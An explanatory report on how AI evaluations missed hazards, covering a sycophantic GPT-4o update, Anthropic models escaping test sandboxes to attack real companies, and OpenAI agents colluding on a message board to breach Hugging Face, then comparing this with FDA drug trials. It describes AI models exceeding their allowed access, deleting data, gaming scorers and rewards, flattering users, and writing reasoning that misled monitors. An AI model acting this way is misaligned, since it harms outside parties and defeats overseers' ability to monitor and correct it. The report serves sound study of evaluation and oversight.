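Money may also affect independence. Transluce is not accepting payment from OpenAI. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture directly for evaluations, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

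At the start of December 2026, Transluce's six weeks were just beginning and most of Apollo's four months remained, so it is too early to judge whether their findings will change anything. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may not achieve much if it has little influence on developers' decisions.

### How long evaluators get

More than 100 outside red-teamers had access to snapshots of GPT-4o for several months before its 2024 launch, according to OpenAI's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had begun giving some staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models. METR said that month that it had less time to test o3 and o4-mini than the earlier o1, and that more elicitation would probably have produced higher scores, according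 to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. OpenAI denied compromising on safety.

Short deadlines leave less time for elicitation, so a threshold test is more likely to underestimate the model's capabilities, and an open-ended search that finds nothing is less reassuring.

Some outside investigators still had little time to do their work in 2026. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack initially had two days at OpenAI's offices, and further invitations extended this to six days each. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

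Apollo's six people will have up to 24 working months between them. This is a large improvement on earlier tests, but the comparison is rough. Apollo is studying a company's training and monitoring rather than checking one model before launch, and red-teamers who had access to a GPT-4o snapshot for months may each have worked on it for only a few days.

### The cost of delay

More testing usually delays release, and pausing training is also expensive. In August 2026, OpenAI paused RL training of models intended for deployment for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the stricter security standards caused significant costs and delays to research. The new monitoring increases the compute used to run the models it covers by an estimated 20%.

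Whether to delay a release for more testing depends partly on what would happen if a fault reached users. Suppose two more weeks of testing would cost $14 million and have a 5% chance of revealing a fault that would otherwise do $400 million of harm. The expected benefit is $20 million, so the developer should wait. But if monitoring after release would catch the fault once a quarter of that harm had been done, testing would save only $5 million (5% of $100 million), and a monitored release would be better. Monitoring helps much less when the harm is sudden or irreversible, as with stolen weights or a released pathogen.

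The developer's calculation may differ from society's. If the developer expected to pay for only half of the $400 million, the two weeks would be worth $10 million to it, and it would release the model even though society would be better off waiting. Users who would have benefited from the model also bear some of the cost of delay, so more testing is not always better for the public.

Another disagreement is over who should bear the burden of proof. OpenAI favours iterative deployment, in which a developer releases a system, learns from its use and improves it. Miles Brundage, the company's former head of policy research, objected that its description of this approach favoured release unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's pause of its long-running model shows iterative deployment working well. It is weaker evidence for learning from millions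 of customers, because the first users were a small, monitored group of employees and OpenAI could withdraw the model whenever it wanted.

A developer that finds a problem late in development may not have to redo all the earlier work. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, it planned to put the same base model through further RL, so it would not have to repeat the expensive pre-training. A problem in the pre-training data requires redoing much more, which is a reason to check the data early.

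Competition makes any delay harder to accept. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders said its pause hurt its competitive position, and that the company had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Anthropic delayed the pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks, and said the decision was unrelated to any security incident. OpenAI has proposed common standards requiring companies to show that they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set level of capability. Careful developers would then lose less ground by waiting, but the proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the standards.

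## Hazards found after models had been evaluated

Developers learn that an evaluation missed something when users complain, an alarm goes off, or someone rereads old records. All three have happened at OpenAI and Anthropic since 2025. Both have described in some detail what they had tested beforehand and what their staff had noticed.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it agreed with users excessively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

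OpenAI had checked the update in four ways. Automated tests of its abilities and behaviour generally looked good. Safety tests, which could block a release, mostly covered harm by malicious users and answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Finally, experienced staff spent time talking to the model. Some said it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

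None of the tests OpenAI required before release measured sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The update scored well but made a few testers uneasy, and OpenAI decided to release it.

The A/B tests were weaker evidence than they seemed because they counted users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had also begun to use as part of the reward in training the update. A model that had learned to please users would do well in both training and the tests, whether or not it was good for them.

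OpenAI watched early use and feedback for two days. By Sunday 27 April it was clear something was wrong, so staff changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Evaluators missed this hazard because no required test checked for it, even though the behaviour was common enough to become obvious within days. They came closest to finding it in the least structured part of the review, but OpenAI gave more weight to the measured results. The company later called the release a mistake and promised to block future releases over behaviour problems, even if the only evidence was an indirect measurement or the testers' judgement.

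### Anthropic's four incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked another company. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and reported three incidents on 30 July. The AI agents it had used to search for the relevant transcripts had missed a set, which staff came across in August while gathering material for METR. They found a fourth incident in that set, from January 2026.

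All four incidents took place in evaluations built by the same outside partner. Each model had to break into a practice target and retrieve a secret. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models ran without their usual filters against hacking, and each of the seven runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of work.

Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. It then used a login leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, copying user data and deleting records. An unreleased research model broke into an outside system but stopped when it identified the system as real. In the January incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task.

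Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that their targets were simulated. In September, after a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Even the research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it stopped in only about 5.5% of attempts when Anthropic reran it from that point.

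Anthropic wrote that its automated audits before release, which are separate from the hacking tests, "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Earlier audits had found milder forms of the same faults, but Anthropic had never tested models on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution.

The audits did pick up a faint signal about Mythos 5. Anthropic had trained one version of the model on exercises designed to teach it appropriate limits, such as accepting that a task was impossible. It trained a second version without these exercises, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy. The second version did slightly worse in the audits, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic released it.

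The company now considers this a mistake. In a later 60-run test for biased reasoning, Mythos 5 scored about 4.1 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, while a version trained on more of these exercises scored about 2.8. Such a test might therefore have revealed a difference that the general audits could not separate from noise.

The audits looked for the right kinds of fault but missed the hazard because they did not create the conditions that brought those faults out in full. The hacking tests created those conditions, and the models misbehaved for hours, but these tests also missed the hazard because they were meant to measure skill. Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards. If someone had read the January transcript at the time, the company would have known about the behaviour before it released Opus 4.6 in February, and months before it released Mythos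 5.

A fault that is rare across all tests can be common in the situation that causes it, so a test of that situation could catch it. The three incidents reported in July involved six runs out of about 141,000, or one in 23,500. But in a later simulation of an impossible hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for Mythos 5.1 and 31% for Opus 5. These rates are probably too high, because Anthropic's auditing tool was set up to provoke the models. Adding an impossible exercise to the audits would still have helped more than running the old scenarios thousands more times.

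Anthropic then searched a much larger collection of about 481 million transcripts. An automated filter picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is reassuring, but a search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The search's designers also knew what those four looked like, which may have made them easier to find.

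A model's reasoning can also mislead the monitors meant to catch its misbehavior. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. Without the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI uses an evaluation called ExploitGym to measure whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. In July 2026, it ran ExploitGym on several models with its usual filters switched off. It launched many agents, each a copy of a model working on its own task, and meant to keep them isolated from the internet and from one another. The agents found a way to leave messages on a shared internal server, and then found a way onto the internet.

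METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and accessed a limited amount of internal data. An unreleased research model drove most of the attack, though agents using GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

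Impossible tasks contributed heavily to the incident described in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The paper reports that ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. These made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

OpenAI's staff and monitoring systems had noticed parts of this behaviour well before the attack.

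| Date in 2026 | What people or systems noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | The information did not reach the leaders of the July response |
| 27 June | An alert about unusual network activity led responders to the evaluation and the message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
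| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity brought down the shared server, and responders found that someone had gained administrator access | Blocked the known routes, and resumed hacking evaluations on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual use of internal accounts | Began stopping the evaluation, and the next day linked it to the attack |

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI made the connection a week after the attack, through an alert about its own systems.

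ExploitGym measured hacking skill and did not test whether agents would stay within their task, so this hazard was also partly one that nobody looked for. But the four ways of missing a hazard do not fully explain the failure, because OpenAI's staff had seen the message board twice before the attack. They needed someone to recognise its importance and stop the evaluation. That required escalation and authority, which a better test would not have provided.

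METR and OpenAI differ somewhat on why the agents attacked. OpenAI puts more emphasis on attempts to look up solutions, while METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked in order to fool it. Many already had the answer to their task but expected the scorer to reject it because they had not obtained it in the intended way. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, and the attack could not have improved their scores. The difference matters for future testing because a test that only offers a model answers to steal might not reveal whether it would attack a third party to learn about its scorer.

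METR focused its investigation on 7–13 July and did not examine how OpenAI had investigated or responded. The account of the earlier warnings therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

### Harm done by the tests

GPT-4o passed its evaluations and caused problems after its public release. During testing, Anthropic's models and OpenAI's agents harmed outsiders who had not agreed to take part in an evaluation. OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

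Hacking evaluations are unusually likely to cause this kind of harm. Evaluators switch off filters to see a model's full ability, set difficult tasks that reward persistence, and run them thousands of times. These conditions are also likely to provoke reckless behaviour, so reading the records can serve as an open-ended search for hazards.

These findings are a poor guide to how often customers will encounter the same behaviour. OpenAI found that adding ChatGPT's instructions and software could reduce a model's tendency to break into surrounding systems during ExploitGym by more than a hundredfold. Anthropic considers its models unlikely to repeat their behaviour in ordinary use, where nobody is asking Claude to carry out an attack.

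Anthropic's later tests suggest that the problem may not be confined to hacking exercises. Anthropic simulated software and data-engineering tasks that a model could not finish without testing or crossing the boundary of its sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs and the older Sonnet 4.6 in 70%, while Mythos 5.1 never tried. Customers sometimes set tasks that turn out to be impossible, but nobody knows how often the other conditions in these simulations occur in real work.

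### Evaluations that changed a decision

Evaluations have also led developers to restrict or cancel releases. In three recent cases, a published threshold clearly governed only one of the decisions.

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview, which preceded Mythos 5, generally available. Tests had shown that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. Anthropic offered it only to a limited group of partners, including organisations that maintain important software, for defensive security work. Anthropic states in a footnote to the model's system card that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". It had concluded under that policy that catastrophic risks remained low.

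The decisive evidence came from finding out how far the model's hacking skill went. The testers had chosen hacking as their subject and also used standard benchmarks, so the search was not completely open. But Anthropic had not set a score in advance that would require it to restrict the model, so it was free either to respond to a danger its thresholds did not cover or to release the model anyway.

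Anthropic made a similar distinction when it released the next model in June. The public version, Fable 5, has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic gave a small number of trusted partners Mythos 5, which has the relevant safeguards lifted.

OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-6 Astra did depend on a threshold, the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if, without human intervention, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and develop working exploits for them. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, based on the model's strong early results.

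Astra scored 100% on the ExploitBench test, but OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen test material during training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Experts also directed Astra at a well-protected browser and operating system, where it found previously unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks. As OpenAI describes them, these results match the definition of Critical much more closely than a benchmark score does. The threshold determined what OpenAI had to do about Astra, but the strongest evidence that the model had crossed it came from expert-led exploration.

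To meet the *Preparedness Framework*'s requirements for a Critical model, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards, and at first limited advanced hacking work to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may also interrupt legitimate work unrelated to security. OpenAI cited both Astra's early evaluation results and the Hugging Face attack as reasons for the delay.

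The attack also led OpenAI to build a new test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks. It checks whether a model will attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without production safeguards, did so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Four weeks later, AISI reported that Astra had attempted attacks on outsiders in 29.2% of its simulated runs.

In Anthropic's simulations, none of its production models attacked a copy of Hugging Face, even though Mythos 5 misbehaved in 82% of runs in another hacking scenario. A variant of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat attacked the copy in 38% of runs. Developers should therefore be cautious about a good result on a test based on one incident, because the model may still misbehave in a fairly similar situation.

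Less is publicly known about how OpenAI decided to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the model it described as more deceptive and more inclined to act without permission. OpenAI may have set a limit on such behaviour beforehand, or its managers may have judged the change unacceptable when they saw it. The stated reasons concern how the model tends to behave, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic had restricted GPT-6 Astra and Mythos Preview mainly because of what those models could do.

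### Hazards that never become public

These cases cannot show how often evaluations succeed. A hazard that reaches millions of users or damages another company's systems is hard to hide, while a developer that notices a fault in training can fix it without telling anyone. Suppose evaluators catch 90 of a model's 100 hazards and miss 10. If the public hears about 8 of the missed hazards but only 9 of those caught, the evaluators will seem to have caught 9 of 17, or about half.

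Anthropic's August post responding to its July incidents gives two examples of problems caught early. In February 2026, staff noticed that Mythos Preview had started writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. They discarded three days of training and changed the exercises that had encouraged this. In April, the company froze changes to its training exercises for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for faults. Anthropic might not have published so much detail without the July incidents.

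Missed hazards can also stay hidden. Anthropic did not discover its January incident until August, after another company's disclosure prompted it to look. A sycophantic reply may do harm that neither the user nor the developer ever recognises. The public record therefore leaves out some hazards that evaluations caught and some that they missed, and nobody can tell from the record alone whether it makes evaluations look better or worse than they are.

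Developers also have reasons not to invite scrutiny. METR worried that a critical report might discourage companies from bringing in outsiders after future incidents. It acknowledged that this worry affected some of its judgements during drafting and editing, but stood by its substantive conclusions. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR said the company had removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report noted.

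### Judging a missing test in hindsight

After an incident, the test that would have caught it seems obvious, and one way to correct for this hindsight is to check what people had written beforehand. By that standard, OpenAI should have tested for sycophancy. Fortune (2025) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointing out that the company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, had an entire section on sycophancy. OpenAI had also been discussing the risk for some time.

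However, the Model Spec covers many behaviours, and OpenAI had thorough tests for only some of them. Before the update, it would have had to guess which of the untested behaviours mattered most. Even a sycophancy test might not have stopped the release. Without a limit agreed in advance, managers could have decided that the favourable A/B results outweighed a poor score, as they did with the testers' unease.

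The scenario missing from Anthropic's audits was harder to foresee. It combined an impossible hacking exercise, a false statement that the internet was unavailable, and mixed evidence about whether the targets were real, and evaluators could have invented many other combinations just as specific. But checking that the sandbox was closed did not require predicting the models' behavior, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

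OpenAI staff had seen the message board before the attack, so the case for earlier action does not depend only on hindsight. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the company's shorter account, published the same day, says they "should have".

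A list of warnings also leaves out everything else that OpenAI's monitors flagged in May and June. Judging the decision not to stop the evaluation on 27 June would require knowing how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. If only one in 1,000 was serious, stopping for every alert would have been very disruptive, but if one in five was, continuing would have been hard to defend.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may reflect hindsight, because the company used its investigation to make its monitors better at recognising the kinds of behaviour involved. The estimate gives little indication of how well the monitors would recognise new kinds of behaviour.

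### Towards a systematic count

A count of hazards found before and after release would be more informative than a few well-known cases. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts is systematic, but it covers only one kind of incident at one company. The OpenAI team that replayed ChatGPT conversations knew of only one significant new kind of misaligned behaviour in the releases it studied, calculator hacking in GPT-5.1. Neither study compares the hazards that evaluators caught with those they missed.

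To make that comparison, developers would have to record every hazard when they found it, including those they fixed before anyone outside the company knew. Each record would need to include the hazard's severity, the method used to find it, and whether the model was in training, internal use or public release. Developers would also need a common rule for when two reports describe the same hazard. Otherwise a company could make its results look better by separately counting each minor fault it caught and grouping together the serious ones it missed.

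The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent investigations of misbehaviour by AI agents. Investigators would establish which models were involved, what safeguards were active, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. They would also examine whether the developer's planned fixes addressed the cause. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could supply the basic facts sooner. Such investigations would make incidents at different companies easier to compare. But because they would begin only after something had gone wrong, they would not cover hazards that evaluators caught in time.

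## Comparison with the staged testing of medicines

Medicine has a partial count of products whose dangers were established only after release, which AI lacks. In the United States, a company cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The FDA then oversees the drug for as long as it is on the market, as the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness* explains. Approval dates and later warnings are public, so researchers can identify and count these drugs.

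### The four phases

Before a developer gives a new drug to people, it sends the FDA its results from animal studies, details of how it makes the drug, and a plan for the trials. According to the FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to the process, reviewers have 30 days to let the trials begin or to impose a clinical hold, a rare step that delays or stops them.

| Phase | Main question | Participants | Usual length | Share of drugs that move on |
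|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How much of the drug can the body tolerate, and what are its immediate side effects? | 20–100 healthy volunteers or patients | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Does the drug seem to work, and what side effects do patients have? | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3 | Does the drug benefit a specific group of patients? | 300–3,000 patients | 1–4 years | 25–30% |
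| 4 | How safe is the drug in wider use? | Several thousand patients | Begins after approval | Not applicable |

Multiplying the shares suggests that only 6–7% of the drugs that enter Phase 1 get through Phase 3.

Each phase gives researchers information they need for the next. Phase 1 shows which doses people can tolerate, and Phase 2 helps researchers choose the questions and methods for Phase 3. The guide gives no numerical pass mark for moving between phases. The developer decides whether to continue and must tell the FDA's reviewers about new trial plans and serious side effects. The FDA can impose a hold if participants face an unreasonable risk. Before applying to sell the drug, the developer needs adequate data from two large controlled trials.

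Starting with a small trial limits how many people a common harm affects. If a drug seriously harmed one person in ten, a trial with 20 volunteers would have an 88% chance of showing it, and would harm two people on average. A trial that gave the drug to 3,000 people straight away would harm about 300.

### A fixed outcome and an open record

A Phase 3 trial is partly a threshold test and partly an open-ended search. Researchers choose a main outcome in advance, such as whether patients have less pain, and decide how to measure and analyse it. They also record adverse events, which are medical problems that participants have during the trial, whether or not the drug seems to be the cause. This includes problems that nobody predicted, such as an unexpected rash.

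The search for unexpected side effects works much better with a control group, whose members take a placebo or another drug. A doctor whose 70-year-old patient has a heart attack has little reason to blame a painkiller. But if 40 of 1,000 patients on the painkiller have heart attacks, compared with 20 of 1,000 on a placebo, researchers can see the excess even though no single case looks unusual. AI evaluators could do the same by giving identical tasks to an old and a new model and asking graders to record anything odd without knowing which model produced which answer.

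An open-ended record of adverse events also produces false alarms. Suppose researchers compare the rates of 100 kinds of adverse event between patients who took a drug and patients who didn't, and take a difference seriously if chance would produce one at least that large only 5% of the time. Even if the drug is harmless, about five kinds of event will seem to differ. Researchers therefore want to confirm a surprising result in another trial, but patients may keep taking the drug in the meantime.

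### Rofecoxib

Merck's painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, went on sale in 1999. Older painkillers such as naproxen can cause ulcers and bleeding, and rofecoxib was meant to be gentler on the stomach. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, a review of this family of drugs, describes how Merck tested this in a trial called VIGOR, which compared rofecoxib with naproxen in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Rofecoxib roughly halved serious damage to the digestive system. But about 0.5% of the patients taking it had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those taking naproxen, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*

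VIGOR had no placebo group, so either rofecoxib had caused heart attacks or naproxen had prevented them. The investigators suggested that naproxen protected the heart, as aspirin does. An analysis of 23 trials with more than 28,000 patients seemed to support them, as it found no significant increase in risk with rofecoxib compared to a placebo or painkillers other than naproxen. However, those patients contributed only a little over 14,000 patient-years, an average of about six months each.

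The FDA received the VIGOR results in June 2000. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* recounts that scientists urged the FDA to require another safety trial, but the agency required only precautions on the label. Warnings about heart attacks and strokes appeared on the label in April 2002.

Merck also had evidence from two trials in Alzheimer's disease. *Reporting bias in medical research* reports that in April 2001 the company's own analysis of these trials showed a significant increase in deaths among patients on rofecoxib, and that Merck did not promptly publish this or disclose it to the FDA. In a letter on Merck's behalf, *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*, Heinley (2006) called any suggestion of improper conduct "simply false". The letter replied to criticism in a debate about drug advertising and did not discuss the Alzheimer's trials.

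The trial that ended rofecoxib's sales was designed to test whether three years of treatment would stop bowel polyps from coming back. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) describes the trial, APPROVe, which gave rofecoxib or a placebo to 2,586 people who had already had a polyp removed. Rofecoxib cut the risk of recurrence by 24%, according to *Colorectal Cancer Chemoprevention*. But 46 patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, strokes or other confirmed clotting problems, compared with 26 on the placebo. The trial stopped in September 2004, two months early, on the advice of its steering committee and outside safety board. Merck withdrew the drug the same month.

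The discovery of this risk in APPROVe was partly planned. Merck had intended to monitor heart problems, and outside committees checked every possible clotting event without knowing which treatment the patient had received. The trial had no formal rule for how large a difference between the groups would stop it. An earlier sign came from ordinary reports that no committee had checked. After about five months, more patients on rofecoxib than on the placebo were developing heart failure or fluid in the lungs. By the end, these problems had affected 17 patients on rofecoxib and 4 on the placebo. However, the numbers were small, and doctors already associated these problems with this type of painkiller.

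In the first 18 months of the trial, 22 patients on rofecoxib and 20 on the placebo had confirmed clotting problems. In the second 18 months, the numbers were 24 and 6. A trial of the same size that ended after 18 months would have looked reassuring.

This doesn't prove that the drug was safe for 18 months. The researchers chose the dividing line after seeing the data, and the early results were still compatible with a doubled risk. *NSAID Use Selectively Increases the Risk of Non-Fatal Myocardial Infarction* shows that VIGOR's patients were followed for under seven months on average, though they took twice the dose.

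More than 80 million people took rofecoxib. *Educating Health Professionals about Drug and Device Promotion* cites an estimate that the drug caused 88,000–140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States alone.

Doctors' records might have revealed rofecoxib's cardiovascular risk sooner. In *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) used British records to check whether rofecoxib users who had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure were more likely to have been taking the drug in the three months before the event than in earlier periods. This method would have shown the risk two years after the drug's launch, more than three years before its withdrawal. Comparing these patients with similar people would have required three years of data.

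The two methods gave quite different estimates of the increase in risk over the whole period, 83% and 18%. The researchers also knew which drug and which harm to look for, whereas a regulator in 2001 would have had to check many drugs against many illnesses and investigate many false alarms. But the regulator already had VIGOR's results, which gave it a reason to check this drug for this harm. As with the message board that OpenAI's staff saw before the attack on Hugging Face, people had noticed the clue but had not acted on it forcefully enough.

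### Why harms appear after approval

Even a trial much larger than APPROVe can miss a rare harm. If 3,000 people take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the side effect's rate. At that rate, 1,000 of every million patients would have it. If only half of the 3,000 take the drug and the rest take a placebo, the bound rises to 1 in 500. Fortune (2017) reports that most FDA approval trials have fewer than 1,000 patients, observed for six months or less.

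Enrolling more patients cannot make up for a short trial if the harm is slow to appear. A six-month trial with 100,000 people will not reveal a side effect that begins after a year.

The Hospitalist reports that Joseph Ross and his colleagues counted later safety events for the 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. By February 2017, there had been 3 withdrawals for safety reasons, 61 new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US drug label) and 59 safety communications. These 123 events affected 71 of the drugs, or 32%. The median delay after approval was a little over four years.

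*Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, published by Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues in February 2026, gives a newer count. Of 560 drugs approved from 2001 to 2019, 130 (23.2%) had at least one withdrawal, new boxed warning or safety communication by the end of 2024. This figure may be lower partly because the newest drugs had been on sale for only about five years.

Doernberg and colleagues also asked whether a 2007 law that expanded the FDA's monitoring powers had made a difference. The share of drugs with a safety action within five years of approval was 20.7% before the law took effect and 14.4% afterwards, but the difference could be due to chance. Among drugs with such an action, the median time from approval to action fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. This may mean the FDA now finds problems sooner, but they found no significant change in timing across all drugs.

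These percentages depend heavily on what researchers count. Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, found later safety actions for 36 of 52 cancer drugs (69%), but they counted ordinary new label warnings, which the other two studies left out. Without those warnings, at most 12 of the 52 drugs (23%) would have counted.

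A safety warning issued after approval does not always mean that a trial was badly run. The National Academies call the discovery of new adverse events after approval "part of the normal, natural history of approved drugs". Ross regarded the FDA's safety communications partly as a sign that its monitoring works, and a regulator that did not monitor approved drugs would have no new risks to report.

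### How far the comparison holds for AI

Detecting a harm that occurs at a given rate takes as many patients as it would independent conversations with a model. Widening exposure in steps makes sense for both medicines and models, but participants in a drug trial agree to take part, investigators record what happens to them, and an outside board can recommend stopping. A staged release of an AI model may lack these features, and without some equivalent it may only spread the harm more slowly.

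Both fields also need a way to collect reports after release. Moslemzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that doctors and patients fail to report more than 90% of serious drug reactions, and add that voluntary reports are especially poor at revealing harms that are common even without the drug, such as heart attacks. Users of an AI model probably also fail to report errors that look ordinary. An accountant who finds an entry missing from a ledger may blame a colleague before suspecting Marten, the hypothetical model that deleted entries.

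However, a drug's composition is fixed. A rofecoxib tablet sold in 2004 contained the same active ingredient as one sold in 1999, so the results of a trial that began in 2000 still applied to the drug patients were taking four years later. AI developers retrain their models, rewrite standing instructions and connect new tools. They could keep old versions available for study, but most users would have switched to newer ones before a three-year trial ended.

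Patients and investigators can behave differently if they know who is receiving a drug, so in the APPROVe trial neither group knew who was taking rofecoxib. AI evaluators also have to hide the test from the model itself because, unlike a drug, a model can behave better if it detects that it is being tested.

The direct harm from most drugs falls only on the people who take them. Antibiotics are a partial exception, because overuse breeds resistant bacteria that infect other people. An AI model can harm people who never chose to use it, for example when someone uses it to attack a company's network, and, as METR argued, it can do damage before its release. A trial that followed only the model's users would miss these harms. It would be much better at detecting emotional dependence on a chatbot, which mainly harms the user and develops slowly, as the harm from rofecoxib may have done.

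Finally, drugs reach users more slowly than AI models do. Rofecoxib took more than five years to reach its 80 million patients, whereas ChatGPT already had several times as many weekly users when OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o. Fast adoption gives a developer less time to react, but it also reveals rare failures sooner. It does not help with harms that take months to develop in each user. Withdrawal is also faster for AI models. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days, while a drug company has to recall tablets from pharmacies and patients' homes.

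### Proposals for drug-style approval

The AI researcher Gary Marcus told a US Senate hearing in May 2023 that the government should license AI much as the FDA approves drugs. *Certified Safe* (2024) also argues for approval regulation of the most advanced models, but warns that it needs significant groundwork before it could be effective. In 2026 the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, quoted in Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI*, said that a drug company has to do about $1 billion worth of work to convince the FDA, and that a similar process "seems like the very least we should have for AI".

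The strongest part of this proposal is that it would require an American developer to persuade someone who does not profit from the release, rather than rely on its own managers' judgement.

*The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) likewise points to FDA-supervised trials as an example of independent checking, but drug companies run many of these trials themselves. Merck paid for the APPROVe trial and held the data, and several of the study's authors worked for the company. Outsiders on the safety board and the committees that checked clotting events provided much of the trial's independence. AI developers could set up similar boards without a new law.

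Critics have two main objections. Reason's *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Wants an FDA-Style Agency for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that a drug takes 12 to 15 years to get from the laboratory to patients, and that more people die from slow approvals than would die if the FDA approved drugs quickly and later withdrew some of them. The article gives no figures for this comparison, but patients can die waiting for a drug that works. In Sky News Arabia's *FDA" للذكاء الاصطناعي.. هل هي فكرة قابلة للتطبيق؟*, the analyst Alan Al-Qareh adds that an AI model is out of date after six months, so a model that waited years for a licence would be obsolete before its release.

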